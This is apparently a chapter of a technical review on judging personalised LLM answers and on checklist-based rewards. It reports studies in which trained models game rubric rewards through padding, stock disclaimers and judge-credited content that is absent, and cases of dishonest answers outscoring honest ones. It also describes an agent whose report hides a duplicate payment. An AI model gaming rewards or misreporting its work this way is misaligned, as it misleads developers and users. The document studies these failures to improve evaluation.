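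Such a check is harder to design for opinions. For the question "Should I believe in God?", the EVALUESTEER test counts the answer that matches the user's values as correct, while someone worried about narrowing people's views would want every user to see more than one position. A developer could let the profile change an answer's tone and examples but not which positions it includes. This would show people views they would otherwise never see, but it would frustrate a believer who asked for an answer from within their own faith.

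## Judging whether a personalised answer serves the user

Only the user really knows whether a personalised answer helped, and asking users is slow. Most of them never write out the answer they wanted, so there is rarely a reference text to compare with. Developers therefore often give the job to an LLM judge. Zhuang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a chatbot with a memory of its user (unrelated to the ratings dataset of the same name). During reinforcement learning, each answer earns

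reward = w_acc · (task score) + w_persona · (user score)

The task score measures whether the answer is correct and usable. An LLM judge assigns the user score by comparing the answer with the user's feedback, past behaviour and apparent traits. GPT-4o then evaluates the finished system.

Researchers also rely heavily on LLM judges to test personalisation. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 personalisation papers from ACL 2025, a large language technology conference. Seventeen used LLM judges and 18 used invented users, but only two ran studies with real users of the system.

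### Ignoring the user and overusing the profile

Suppose a user's profile mentions liver disease and a love of marathons, and the user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take. An answer that gives the standard maximum without mentioning the liver is *under-personalised*, because it ignores a relevant fact about the user. An answer that compares spacing out doses to pacing a marathon is *over-personalised*, because the user's hobby has no bearing on the question. A judge has to catch both errors, which can occur in the same answer.

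*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) calls over-personalisation a central challenge now that the leading labs are deploying personalised agents. It tests for answers that keep bringing up the same preference, mention private facts in the wrong setting, or use facts the user has asked the system to drop. *OP-Bench* (2026) cites earlier research showing that needless personal references make a reply feel intrusive and take more effort to read.

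*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) attributes the problem to language models' tendency to reuse and extend whatever is in their context, so any preference retrieved from memory influences the answer, even if it is irrelevant. An LLM judge reads the same profile and may well have the same tendency.

### Tests with real conversations

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested personalisation in three stages, using 550 conversations from 50 real chatbot users. The raters at every stage were three paid crowd workers, not the users themselves, so like the InstructGPT labellers they had to imagine what someone else would want.

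*The first stage was extracting facts about a user from past conversations.* Llama 3.3 70B listed the facts, and the crowd workers checked 1,983 of them. The share they found doubtful or wrong was 22 percentage points higher for facts from real conversations than for facts from synthetic ones. Over half of the problems were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user "is learning French". Another 16% confused the task with the person, as when the model took the five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter to be the user's own. In the same way, one question about a liver ward could put "is a doctor" into a patient's profile, and a judge using that profile would reward answers suited to a doctor.

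A small classifier trained on the workers' labels caught 93% of the faulty facts, but about four in ten of the facts it flagged were not faulty. In a trial with 250 facts, sending the flagged ones back for revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

*The second stage was choosing which facts matter for a new request.* The workers and five language models judged 3,969 fact-request pairs. Each worker marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), averaged 0.43 between workers, 0.60 between models and 0.30 between a model and a worker. The models largely shared the mistake of marking too many facts as relevant, so checking one LLM judge against another could easily miss it.

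The instructions may explain part of this gap. They told both workers and models to mark a fact as relevant if it would change the response "in ANY way", including its tone or examples. One model marked "The user is a creative individual" as relevant to a question about modes and scales in music, because a creative person might like different examples. This is a fair reading of the instructions, but the workers seem to have applied a stricter and more sensible standard that the instructions didn't state.

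A model can learn much of that standard. Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the workers' majority votes. Of the facts the model marked relevant, the share that the workers had also marked relevant rose from 27% to 61%. However, it found only 67% of the facts the workers considered relevant, down from 94% before training. Its overall accuracy was 87%, compared with 72% for the best untrained model. The published figures imply that marking every fact irrelevant would have scored about 82%, higher than any of the untrained models. The test set had only about five requests, however.

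In the third stage, five models wrote answers to requests with and without the facts that the workers had marked as relevant. The workers compared the two answers without knowing which was which, on a scale where 3 was neutral and 5 strongly favoured the personalised one. In 54.6% of cases, they rated the personalised answer equal to or worse than the generic one. Their average rating was 3.18, just above neutral, while the averages of the five LLM judges ranged from 3.41 to 4.02.

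The judges' ratings correlated with the workers' average at 0.11 to 0.38. Reward models trained on the workers' ratings reached a correlation of about 0.3, but the whole study had only 80 pairs of answers, which is very little to train on.

These correlations also need comparing with how well the workers agreed among themselves. The average correlation between two workers, ρ, was only 0.325. If workers are interchangeable, the expected correlation of a fourth worker with the average of the first three is

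ρ / √((1 + 2ρ) / 3) = 0.325 / 0.742 ≈ 0.44

and a perfect predictor of the opinion they share would reach

√(3ρ / (1 + 2ρ)) ≈ 0.77

By this rough estimate, the best LLM judge was slightly worse than one more crowd worker would be, and far from the ceiling.

Several open-weight judges also scored answers higher merely for mentioning the profile, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". The workers hardly cared either way, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked such answers down by 0.39 points. The models that mentioned the profile most often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions most as judges, although only five models were compared. This tendency could matter for a lab like DeepSeek, whose policy serves as its own judge during training.

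### Naming the error in a single answer

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can tell the two errors apart. The benchmark has 403 synthetic conversation histories, each with one correct answer and one containing a deliberate error. In one history, a user insists that a degree course must be fully online, then gets regular working hours and says a hybrid course is fine. The faulty answer still filters for online courses, a requirement the user did state but has since dropped.

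The judge reads the history and one answer, then labels the answer as right, under-personalised or over-personalised. Some wrong answers, such as those that use an outdated fact instead of the current one, are both under-personalised and over-personalised, so either label counts as correct. Two graduate students did the same task for 100 of the histories.

| Judge | Under-personalised answers caught (of 36) | Over-personalised answers caught (of 40) | Mixed errors caught (of 24) | Correct answers wrongly flagged (of 100) |
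|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (average) | 94.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 70.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 54.2% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 54.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 1.0% |

The students did much better than Kimi K2.5 on under-personalised answers, getting 34 of 36 right against its 23. One of those answers recommended a gym's nutrition bar for a child whose mother had repeatedly mentioned a severe peanut allergy. The answer looks fine on its own, so the judge has to notice that it doesn't account for the allergy.

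The students were much worse at spotting over-personalisation. Kimi K2.5 caught more of it but also wrongly flagged a quarter of the correct answers. The students may have overlooked stray personal references, or they may have noticed them but not considered them errors. The second explanation would fit the crowd workers' indifference to such references.

The judges also include Claude Opus 4.6, but the public version of the paper leaves out its individual results. The published averages suggest it did well. All five judges averaged 64.4% on a separate sample of 50 histories, while the four in the table averaged 56.3% on the full benchmark. If the sample was typical, Opus caught about 97% of the errors, since 5 × 64.4 − 4 × 56.3 ≈ 97. With so few histories, the true figure could be much lower, and Opus may have had an advantage because a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generated the test.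 Even so, the best judge can probably do better than the 63.9% in the table.

The judges often detected a problem but got its direction wrong. Across all five judges, 26.6% of the verdicts on under-personalised answers were "over-personalised". A developer who acted on those verdicts would make the chatbot personalise its answers even less.

Highlighting the relevant parts of the history barely helped the judge, so finding the facts wasn't the main difficulty. Removing those parts raised the share of correct answers wrongly flagged from 12.4% to 67.6% in the sample of 50, presumably because a correct use of the user's history looks invented when the judge can't see its source. A judge given a shorter history than the chatbot could therefore penalise good personalisation.

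The same judges did much better when they saw both answers together, choosing the correct one 89.0% of the time. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, the correct one scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9% and scored lower in about 1%. In training that compares several answers to one request, these scores would often fail to distinguish a better answer from a worse one, but would rarely rank the worse one higher.

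### Pretending to know the user

The errors in that benchmark involve real facts from the user's history. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested what happens when a model has no such facts and pretends it does. Qwen3.5-27B answered 100 requests normally, then answered them again after being told to write as if it knew the user well. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, rated both sets of answers on a scale that nominally ran from 1 to 10.

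| What the judge rated | Normal answers | Pretending to know the user | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 8.06 | 6.46 | −20% |
| Personalisation, with no profile | 1.90 | 8.89 | +369% |
| Personalisation, with a list of traits | 4.87 | 5.48 | +13% |
| Personalisation, with a written persona | 0.81 | 1.78 | +120% |

The 369% rise comes from a judge that had no information about the user. It could only assess whether an answer sounded personal, and these answers did. The other two versions of the judge had a randomly chosen profile, which either set of answers could fit only by luck. Their scores rose by 0.6 and 1.0 points. The 1.0-point rise amounts to 120% only because it starts from 0.81, which is below the scale's supposed minimum. Still, pretending raised all three personalisation scores while quality fell by a fifth. An instruction to be warm also raised all three.

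Spohn and colleagues designed a test in which such tricks don't work. The judge never rates personalisation. It only marks how far an answer shows each of ten style traits, such as being casual or elaborate. The benchmark randomly decides which traits each simulated user likes and keeps this secret. An answer y then scores

Σ_j p_j · J_j(y)

where J_j is the judge's mark for trait j, and p_j is positive if the user likes the trait and negative if not. Suppose the judge is too generous and gives every answer 8 for being elaborate. For users who like elaborate answers this adds 8 times the strength of their preference, and for those who dislike them it subtracts the same amount. The random signs are independent of any answer written without knowledge of the user, so the average of p_j · J_j is the average of p_j, which is zero, times the average of J_j. A chatbot that ignores the user therefore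 scores zero on average, whatever the judge's biases.

In a version of this test with a midpoint of 5.5, the normal, pretending and warm answers all scored between 5.42 and 5.52.

Because the tastes are random, the test also can't measure whether a system would use a fact like liver disease sensibly, which depends on what the fact means. A good score shows only that the system can infer an arbitrary style preference from how a user writes.

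### Why one study found 90% agreement

The same judge model, gpt-oss-120b, did far better in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026). Li, Zhong and Kamalloo wrote user profiles from people's posts on the social network Bluesky and trained small models to use them. They tested the models on URS Bench, a collection of real requests for advice, creative ideas and leisure suggestions. To check the judge, they had nine computer science graduate students read a profile and two answers to a request, then choose the one that was "more personalized and useful". The judge agreed with the majority in 90.14% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80.

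The study collected 419 human choices, but no whole number out of 419 gives 90.14%, so the number of pairs must have been smaller. A result of 128 out of 142 would fit, with about three votes per pair. Sampling error would then be about five points either way, which still leaves agreement well above what the other studies found.

Part of the difference probably comes from the question the judge was asked. The judge was choosing between two answers, the format in which the *PERSEVALBENCH* judges scored 89%. The question also combined "personalized" with "useful", so an answer that made its use of the profile obvious had an advantage with both the students and the judge. One of the study's own training examples suggests names for an orange cat to an intensive care doctor who likes Brussels sprouts, including "Cortisol" and "Brussel". These names are personalised, but the doctor may not want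 a cat whose name is a reminder of work.

The pairs may also have been easier to judge. They came from two small models before and after fine-tuning, which had raised the judge's average scores for them by 1.7 and 0.8 points, whereas the crowd workers in Zhang and colleagues' study compared two answers from the same capable model, written with and without a few facts. The judge had also written the training data for the fine-tuned models, so it may have favoured its own style. That wouldn't explain why the students made the same choices, unless they liked that style too.

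Whether the 90% figure is evidence about serving users depends mostly on the raters. A majority vote hides the students who disagreed, and the study doesn't report how often they did. The profiles also didn't belong to the people who had sent the requests, so no actual user could have been unhappy with the chosen answer. The figure therefore shows only that the judge and the students read a profile in much the same way.

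In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, GPT-4.1 also agreed closely with two human raters (weighted kappa 0.87). The model and the raters followed the same guidelines for comparing answers with a known intent and grading each type of error. The crowd workers and models that chose relevant facts also shared instructions but agreed far less, so shared instructions probably help only when they define what counts as an error.

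Raters may agree less often when they have to judge by someone else's tastes. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), people judging personalised requests agreed with each other 40% of the time and with LLM judges 50% of the time, while the LLM judges always agreed with each other. The researchers consider these results inconclusive because there were so few items.

### Asking the users themselves

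Balepur and colleagues avoided the problem of outside raters by having users rate the output themselves. Their tool infers a profile from papers that a researcher selects, suggests ways to tailor a literature report, and then writes it. In 90-minute interviews, 21 researchers found 73% of the profiles, suggestions and reports satisfactory. Four LLM judges tried to predict these ratings, and none did better than always guessing the most common rating. Users' complaints included profiles that overstated their expertise and suggestions that drifted from their question.

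The LLM judges also favoured personalisation more than the users did. With simulated users, an LLM judge chose the personalised suggestions over generic ones over 90% of the time. In an earlier study, five real users liked about 60% of the personalised suggestions and about 60% of the generic ones. But all five preferred the personalised report to a generic one, so the tool seemed to help them.

These interviews differ from the URS Bench study in both the raters and the question. The judges had to predict satisfaction with a single output instead of choosing between two. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing users unlabelled generic and personalised answers to their own request, then asking an LLM judge with their history to predict which one they choose. If the judge still matched 90% of the choices, the question format would explain most of the gap. If its accuracy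 fell to near chance, the 90% would mainly reflect the use of outside raters.

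## Scoring with a checklist written for each request

A judge model that rates an answer also has to determine what a good answer to that request would look like. A rubric reward defines this in advance with a written checklist, and each request can have its own. Rubric rewards are the main attempt so far to make the score reflect the details of each request.

### Who writes the list and who marks it

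The usual formula is

reward = (total weight of the criteria the answer meets) / (total of all positive weights)

A criterion that describes a flaw, such as "recommends an unsafe dose", has a negative weight, so an answer that meets it loses points. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1.

Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations. Training needs far more checklists than that, so developers mostly have language models write them. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a reference answer to each question and had it write 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9, for avoiding a common mistake). A small model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the trained model's answers against these criteria during training.

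*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes another way to write the lists. Small models answer each request with varying success, and a larger model reads the answers and lists the ways they could fail. If code can check an item, such as "contains the letter R at least three times", a program scores it alongside the judge.

### What a checklist adds

A developer can read a checklist and see why an answer lost points, which isn't possible with a single score, such as 1.2, from a scalar reward model. Checklists can also carry expert knowledge that the judge lacks. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with a judge that marked answers out of ten, the model scored 23.9% on HealthBench. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and turning the reference answer into criteria raised it to 35.9%. Criteria written by physicians did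 about as well (34.8%), while criteria that a language model wrote without a reference answer gave 32.0%. In all the checklist runs, the judge read the whole list and gave one overall mark, without using the formula. HealthBench also scores answers with checklists, which probably favours models trained on them.

The comparisons above are with a judge model, but the 2025 checklist paper also compared its method with ordinary reward models, by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference pairs labelled by each. On FollowBench, which tests requests with several stated constraints, the original model met all the constraints 71.4% of the time. Training with checklists raised this to 75.3%, while training with reward models from Skywork and ArmoRM lowered it to 69.5% and 70.4%. The difference was largest for constraints on content, such as a request to consider inflation as well, where training with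 checklists scored 66.4% and training with Skywork's model scored 52.8%. Checklists helped most with needs that users had stated. On AlpacaEval, a test of general preference, training with Skywork's model did better, with a length-corrected win rate of 41.5% against 37.1% for checklists.

### How easy criteria outweigh the critical one

Suppose someone with toothache writes, "I've taken 20 paracetamol since this morning. When can I take the next one?" Twenty standard tablets contain 10 grams, two and a half times the usual daily maximum, and the person needs emergency care even if they feel well. One answer gives this warning in four sentences. Another is a long, tidy guide to toothache and painkillers that leaves out the advice to go to hospital. The table shows how both answers score on a plausible checklist, using the weights from Gunjal and colleagues.

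| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency help now | 1.0 | Met | Missed |
| States the maximum daily dose | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Warns that cold remedies also contain paracetamol | 0.7 | Missed | Met |
| Suggests other ways to ease toothache | 0.7 | Missed | Met |
| Explains the risk to the liver | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | Met | Met |

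The short answer scores 2.3 / 3.7, or 0.62, and the guide scores 2.7 / 3.7, or 0.73. Doubling the weight on emergency help would put the short answer ahead, by 0.70 to 0.57. Adding two more easy criteria that only the guide meets, each with a weight of 0.7, would put the guide ahead again.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that real checklists have this weakness. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the shift of about one point from rewording alone. Recommending a risky test that the patient didn't need did not lower the reward.

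### Higher scores and worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such a reward, using about 12,500 medical questions with model-written checklists. To limit marking errors, they used a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 92% of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when judging with the checklist, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when judging without it.

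| Average rating without the checklist (1 to 7) | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As the model met more of the criteria that ask for content, its answers to the same question tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. Accuracy may therefore have fallen mainly because the model made more claims.

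The size of the reversal depends partly on how the panel judged. When judging without a checklist, the panel had to rate conciseness and mark down answers that list many items and get several wrong, which favours the shorter original. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. No people compared the answers, and judge models can disagree sharply about this kind of training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a checklist both preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs. On science questions, one preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. The evidence of harm is therefore stronger for medicine than for science.

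### Why lists miss tone, proportion and restraint

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the criteria by what they reward. Criteria for including something in an answer made up 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding something made up 8.6%. Nearly half the total weight was for stating specific facts, such as why blood becomes more dilute in pregnancy. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

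The imbalance is hard to avoid. An expert can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could mislead or ramble. Tone and proportion are also qualities of the whole answer. Each paragraph of the toothache guide might be accurate and useful on another day, but the guide is too long and leaves out things it should include. Under the formula, adding a paragraph may meet another criterion and rarely undoes one already met, so the policy isn't rewarded for stopping.

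Some lists include criteria for style, but these depend on context too. One criterion in the medical checklists is "clear, jargon-free language that a layperson can understand", which suits a patient but could annoy a doctor. Whoever writes the list sees only the request and, like a labeller, has to imagine who is asking. If the writer includes everything that either a patient or a doctor might want, the highest-scoring answer will be one that tries to serve both. Criteria inferred from a user's profile could narrow the list, provided the inferences are right.

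Adding a criterion for restraint doesn't guarantee restraint either. Early in the 2025 checklist work, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers added a criterion to every list, with the maximum weight, requiring a direct reply in a fitting tone and without off-topic material. But in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found that during chat training with ordinary checklists, scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily while the total score rose. The policy could give up those few points and gain more on other criteria.

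### Credit for content that isn't there

Even a well-written checklist depends on the judge to mark it correctly. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and used GPT-5.5 to delete the parts that met the criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and the checklist requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ by region, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

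During training, the model learns to exploit such errors. When Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly earned credits early in training and 65% by the end. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Overall quality also fell less than half as much with this better judge, but the trained model's answers were still worse than the original model's.

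To address this, Fan and Yoon have the judge give each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Their system also rewrites vague criteria between stages of training, for instance changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Together with other changes, this raised scores on a hard subset of HealthBench by about 2.5 to 3.2 points.

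### Dropping criteria at random

Many checklists contain stock items such as "well-organized", and a policy can learn to satisfy them with the same bulleted summary every time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to prevent this by removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all the answers to a request on the same shortened list, so the scores remained comparable.

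They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked its progress with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On hard medical questions, the ordinary run's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. Dropping half the criteria raised the average score from Claude over the last third of training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on research questions.

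Most of this gain came from a slower decline. The ordinary run had peaked at 67.5% on research questions, so a developer who stopped it there would have had a better model than either run produced later. Finding that peak requires regular checks by a stronger judge, which in this case cost 20 times as much per word. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't afford those checks. It can't add a criterion that is missing from the checklist.

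Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a group raises that to 50%, and the researchers found that this improved results further.

### Grouping criteria that must all hold

Another remedy is to award points only for complete groups of criteria. The toothache checklist could have one group for the overdose (emergency help, the maximum dose and the risk to the liver), with a weight of 2.0, and another for everything else, with a weight of 1.7. The short answer completes only the overdose group and scores 2.0 / 3.7, or 0.54, while the guide completes only the other group and scores 0.46. The guide's extra advice can no longer make up for the missing instruction to get emergency help, but this depends on the grouping.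 If emergency help had its own group, the guide would score higher, at 0.73 to 0.54.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested grouping on medical questions with Qwen3-4B. It measured *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's detailed checklists, and *appropriateness*, the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly states an emergency referral.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
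|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

With the weighted sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. ProRubric, the version in the last row, answered with 5,300 characters and met both. Each of its groups has a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

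A single overall mark and partial credit within groups both did as well as strict grouping, so strict grouping may not be what helps. In all of these versions, no criterion earns points entirely by itself. They all still left appropriateness far below the original model's 54.1. Training the model to imitate ready-made good answers raised appropriateness to 66.3 with about the same coverage as ProRubric, but that model did worse on multiple-choice tests of medicine and science.

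In creative and practical writing, by contrast, training with the ordinary weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and both judges preferred the trained model in nearly every pair. The collapse in medicine therefore doesn't predict how checklists affect stories or letters. The researchers suggest that writing models may work new material into a text while medical models append it, but they leave the question open.

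### Counting what the answer didn't need

A checklist measures what search engineers call *recall*, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add *precision*, the share of the answer's sentences that are both correct and needed for some criterion. Sentences that repeat one another share the credit for a criterion, so padding lowers precision. The reward combines the two as a harmonic mean, which in its simplest form is

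reward = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If every sentence of the short toothache answer is needed, its precision is 1 and its reward is 2 × 1 × 0.62 / 1.62, or 0.77. If only 40% of the guide's sentences are needed, its reward is 2 × 0.4 × 0.73 / 1.13, or 0.52.

With the standard reward, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original's 10.6% of the time. With the new reward, it preferred them 68.0% of the time, and on HealthBench the figure rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. The new reward is the clearest success among these remedies. Its weakness is that it treats text as needed only if it helps satisfy the checklist, so a sentence that calms a frightened parent would probably count as padding unless a criterion covered it.

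### Balancing the kinds of criteria

Xia and colleagues addressed the loss of conciseness by sorting the chat criteria into five kinds, such as factual reliability and communication style, and giving each kind equal influence. For each kind, they subtracted the average score across all the answers to a request and divided by the spread, then averaged the results across kinds. Skipping the division makes things worse because the kind with the most widely spread scores dominates.

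Late in training, the balanced reward averaged 72.5% on Arena-Hard, a test of chat answers, compared with 67.4% for the ordinary checklist score and 69.5% for the better version of random dropping. In medicine, where the checklists were already more balanced, the balanced reward did no better than random dropping.

The same study also gives a reason not to replace reward models with checklists. An ordinary Skywork reward model alone reached 77.1% on Arena-Hard, the chat test, almost ten points more than the checklist reward. Combining the two raised the result to 79.6%, after the researchers removed from the reward model's score whatever the checklist already explained. Arena-Hard measures overall preference, which reward models learn to predict, while FollowBench counts stated constraints, much as a checklist does. The two kinds of reward seem to capture different things, but neither test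 includes users whose needs go unstated.

### Repairing the list before training

Developers can also look for holes in a checklist before a policy learns to exploit them. For example, a checklist for a question about the capital of France might require only that the answer name Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia would get full marks. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a judge confirms that it is bad, and another model revises the checklist to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

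Across nine sets of preference pairs, scoring with the repaired lists identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for lists written in one go and 74.0% for the best earlier method. The repaired lists beat those written in one go by 12.8 points on one set of maths problems but only 4.1 on chat. An attacker can easily show that a sum is wrong, but a judge may not recognise a slightly cold tone as a defect worth repairing.

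### When no confident answer is warranted

A checklist can reward an answer that a careful responder should refuse to give. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) collects 169 questions that the supplied documents can't answer. One calls for a single figure, without hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and very weak evidence on treating hospital patients. A checklist written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that the absence of trials meant zero probability, and 15 points for avoiding any language of uncertainty. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer that the documents don't support any figure scored 36.

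The researchers tested checklists from eleven models on 150 of the questions. For each list, Claude Opus 5 tried to write a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one. It succeeded on 8% of the questions with lists by Opus 5 and on 26% with lists by GPT-5.4-mini. On the 45 hardest questions, it succeeded 36% of the time against even the best lists, but never against lists written from the answer key. These percentages depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. When three models judged the same set of 45 lists and attempts, the success rates were 33%, 67% and 76%.

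Scoring can go wrong in the same way on the paracetamol question. If the user hasn't mentioned their weight or their liver, the right answer is partly "it depends", which loses marks under a criterion that requires one definite figure. Warning the models that write the checklists about overclaiming did not close the gap. Rewarding caution everywhere would penalise answers that are rightly confident, so the benchmark also has 48 questions that the documents do answer, 36 of them worded to look like traps. On those, a good checklist has to give the confident answer the higher score.

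## Conversations, software agents and robots

Suppose someone tells a shopping agent, "Order me something for a headache, but no ibuprofen." An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser. The agent picks paracetamol and pays, but the page times out, so it pays again. Then it reports, "Your paracetamol is on its way." A reward model that scores only this message can't detect the second payment, because the message would be the same if the agent had paid once.

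To judge the work, a reward model needs the *trajectory*, the record of what happened between the request and the end of the task. For a coding agent, *AgentLens* (2026) includes in the trajectory the messages, commands, file edits, attempts to check the work and final state of the files. Even with this record, the reward model has to apply rules that nobody wrote down, such as not paying twice. In a long chat, it has to notice that a remark from twenty messages ago ("my liver isn't great") makes a good-looking answer wrong.

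Mistakes can also take a long time to show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a set of 1,794 annotated coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. It adds that restoring an agent's own files doesn't undo what the agent has done to outside services, and that agent software often keeps no record of those effects. When an agent operates a computer through its screen, the reward model usually sees only one screenshot per step, according to *CUARewardBench* (2025). It may be unable to tell whether a click overwrote a file in a closed folder.

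### What a comparison of two action sequences means

People who compare trajectories often see only short clips, because whole ones take too long to watch. Most methods assume that the rater prefers the clip in which more reward adds up. This sum is the clip's *partial return*, and it goes into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of a single score:

p(A over B) = sigmoid( total reward in A − total reward in B )

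Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge something else, namely how far the actions fell short of the best ones available. They call this shortfall *regret*. If V(s) is the most reward that anyone could still collect from situation s, and actions have predictable results, then

regret = V(start) − [ reward in the clip + V(end) ]

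p(A over B) = sigmoid( regret of B − regret of A )

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1. Clip A shows two steps towards the goal and clip B shows two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the first formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Clip A ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip B ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The second formula gives A a 98% chance of being preferred, which is surely closer to what people would choose.

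The choice of formula also affects what a reward model can learn from the labels. Adding a constant to every score is harmless when the model ranks single responses, but adding one to the reward for every step can change which behavior is best. For example, if the reward for each step changes from −1 to +1, the robot maximizes its total reward by never reaching its goal. Labels that compare partial return between clips of equal length are the same in both cases, but labels based on regret can distinguish them.

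Luck causes a similar problem. If a safe action earns 0 and a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, the gamble is worth taking on average. It wouldn't be if the prize were 9. With either prize, a rater who always picks the better outcome ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, so the labels don't show whether to gamble. An agent might gamble by deleting old data without a backup. If nothing breaks, the outcome looks fine, and only a rater who judges the decision will mark it down.

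Knox and colleagues tested both accounts with 50 people, who gave 1,812 preferences about clips of a delivery van on a grid after learning the reward or penalty for each move. Regret predicted their choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses mean that regret and partial return gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57% and 54%, so both leave most of the variation unexplained. With enough of these preferences, both led to near-optimal driving, though regret did so more often with small datasets.

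The main objection to regret is that it assumes the rater knows the best actions. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure and wrongly believes that if the robot leaves the grid on the left, it will reappear on the right, near the treasure. This person prefers clips in which the robot goes left. A system that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will infer that they value the left edge itself.

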